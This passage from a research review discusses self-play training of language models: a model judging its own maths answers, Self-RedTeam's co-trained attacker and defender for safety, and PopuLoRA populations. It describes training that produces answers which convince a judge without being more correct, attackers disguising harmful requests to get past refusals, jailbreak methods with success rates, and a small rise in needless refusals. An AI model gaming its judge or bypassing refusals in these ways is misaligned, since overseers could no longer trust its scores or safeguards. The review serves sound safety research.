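Starting from the original model, self-play did about as well as training on the existing requests, and the differences are too small to rank the methods. When self-play was used as a second stage of training, the version with the quality reward gained 2.2 points, while the purely competitive version lost 0.9. Self-play raised the win rate on one group of conversational questions from 28.7% to 46.3%, but results fell on another group that resembles what people ask chatbots. Kuba and colleagues think the Challenger's requests were too orderly to prepare the model for the second group.

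The method needs no existing set of requests, but human preferences still enter through the reward model. The choice of reward model also made a large difference. With the one that favoured Python, higher training scores did not lead to better AlpacaEval results under any of the methods. The published results use a different reward model, which proved much more reliable.

### Answers that convince the judge

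Self-play can make a scorer's mistakes worse, because training searches for whatever scores well. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on school mathematics problems. A language model had to answer each problem without working through it, which kept its accuracy low. It then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained to produce more of the answers it had accepted. Zhou used the correct answers only to check the results.

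After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate barely changed, so the earlier rise in acceptance came from training on the judge's verdicts.

A panel of different judges did not solve the problem. Zhou had three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, assess the answers and counted only those that all three accepted. Averaged over three training runs, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before self-play and 65% afterwards. Training directly against the panel's verdict did not help either. Although the judges have different makers, they all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Varied judges, like varied opponents, therefore cannot expose a weakness that they all share.

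Making the judge produce its own answer before using the one it was given cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%.

The problem is less severe when the model is usually right. The judge can mistakenly accept only wrong answers, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the model's true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it got 76% to 88% of problems right before self-play, and the gap was only about 9 to 12 percentage points.

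Zhou's judge was a language model following instructions, whereas the main scorer in Language Self-Play is a trained reward model. Zhou's finding applies more directly to Language Self-Play's quality reward, which also comes from a language model reading a finished response. Zhou's remedy would be hard to use there, because a good reply to a request for advice, unlike a correct answer to a sum, can differ completely from the one the judge would have written.

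### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, usually with a fixed set of examples. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed set with an attacker that learns at the same time. Their system, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.

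The attacker starts with a harmful or a harmless request and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request so that the defender complies, or make a harmless one look suspicious so that the defender refuses. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the defender refused. If harmlessness and appropriate refusal are each worth one point, the defender's rewards are as follows, and the attacker gets the opposite:

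| Request | Defender refuses | Defender answers harmlessly | Defender answers harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Because some requests are harmless, the defender cannot succeed by refusing everything. Shaped rewards also encourage both roles to use the right format and encourage the attacker to preserve the original request's intent.

The group proves that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of this game, the defender responds safely to every request. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores 0. If some request led to a response that scored below 0, the attacker would send that request, and the defender would do better by refusing. Real training may not reach an equilibrium, and "safe" here means only that the reward model scores the response at least 0.

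The main comparison is with a defender trained on fixed attacks. Both defenders were also trained to imitate ordinary helpful responses, to preserve their conversational ability. The table shows how often versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave harmful responses to four sets of adversarial requests.

| Test set | Before safety training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
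| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Across all the safety tests, the group reports an average relative improvement of 17% over training on fixed attacks. Self-play also slightly increased unnecessary refusals. On harmless requests that look suspicious, the self-play model complied 96.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on fixed attacks.

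Without the practice on ordinary responses, self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, because the model had to write the attacks. It also trained on 50% more samples, which may account for some of the improvement. When the practice on ordinary responses was included, the two methods took about the same time.

Liu and colleagues used WildGuard for training and for some of the tests, so its mistakes could have inflated the results. To check, they trained another model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard. The new model did better than the original on 8 of 11 measures, even though WildGuard still scored part of the evaluation. Tests with other judges also showed improvements. These results make it unlikely that the model had merely learned to fool WildGuard, though Zhou's results show that judges from different families can share mistakes.

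The group also used three existing attack methods that adapt to the model they are attacking, which makes them harder tests than a fixed list of requests. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play cut the success rate of PAIR from 22% to 11% and of AutoDAN from 17% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. But the main results don't include an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the finished defender, the test that exposed weaknesses in *Laser Tag* and Go.

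When the group trained an attacker against a defender that could not learn, the attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. When the defender kept learning, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. Training the two together therefore produced more varied practice, but an attacker facing a frozen model might rely on one tactic, because it needs only one that works.

Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender also share a network, so the attacker may overlook the same things as the defender. Liu and colleagues mention two concurrent projects, AdvGame and WaltzRL, that train models for safety through online interaction. They also mention another project that used population-based training to defend against instructions hidden in the text a model reads.

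### Populations of language models and their cost

Creus Castanyer and colleagues come closest to comparing the resources needed by a population and by a single self-playing model. Their system, PopuLoRA, has four problem-setters and four solvers. Each is an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model. An adapter takes up tens of megabytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for the full model. PopuLoRA pairs setters with solvers of similar strength, much as AlphaStar chose some of its opponents. Every ten steps, it replaces the weakest quarter of each group with modified or combined copies of the best.

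The average member of the population scored 27.0% on a test of recent competitive programming problems, compared with 17.3% for a single model that set and solved its own problems. Across the mathematics tests, the scores were 38.2% and 34.1%. Even the weakest member had a higher overall score than the single model. The solvers' success rates kept rising and falling as the setters found harder problems, instead of levelling off.

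The single model received as much computation as one adapter, so the population of eight received several times as much training in total. More training might not have helped the single model much, since it had already settled on easy problems, but a fair test of efficiency would give both the same total computation.

The adapted models also share almost all their weights, so they may all make the base model's mistakes, as members of a population stored in one network can. No 2026 study appears to have compared the computation needed to train a population of separate large models with that needed to train one model through self-play. Training eight full models, each for as long as a single model, would take roughly eight times the computation, not counting any matches between them. PopuLoRA's tests measure skill at programming and mathematics, not whether its population is harder for a new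 adversary to exploit.
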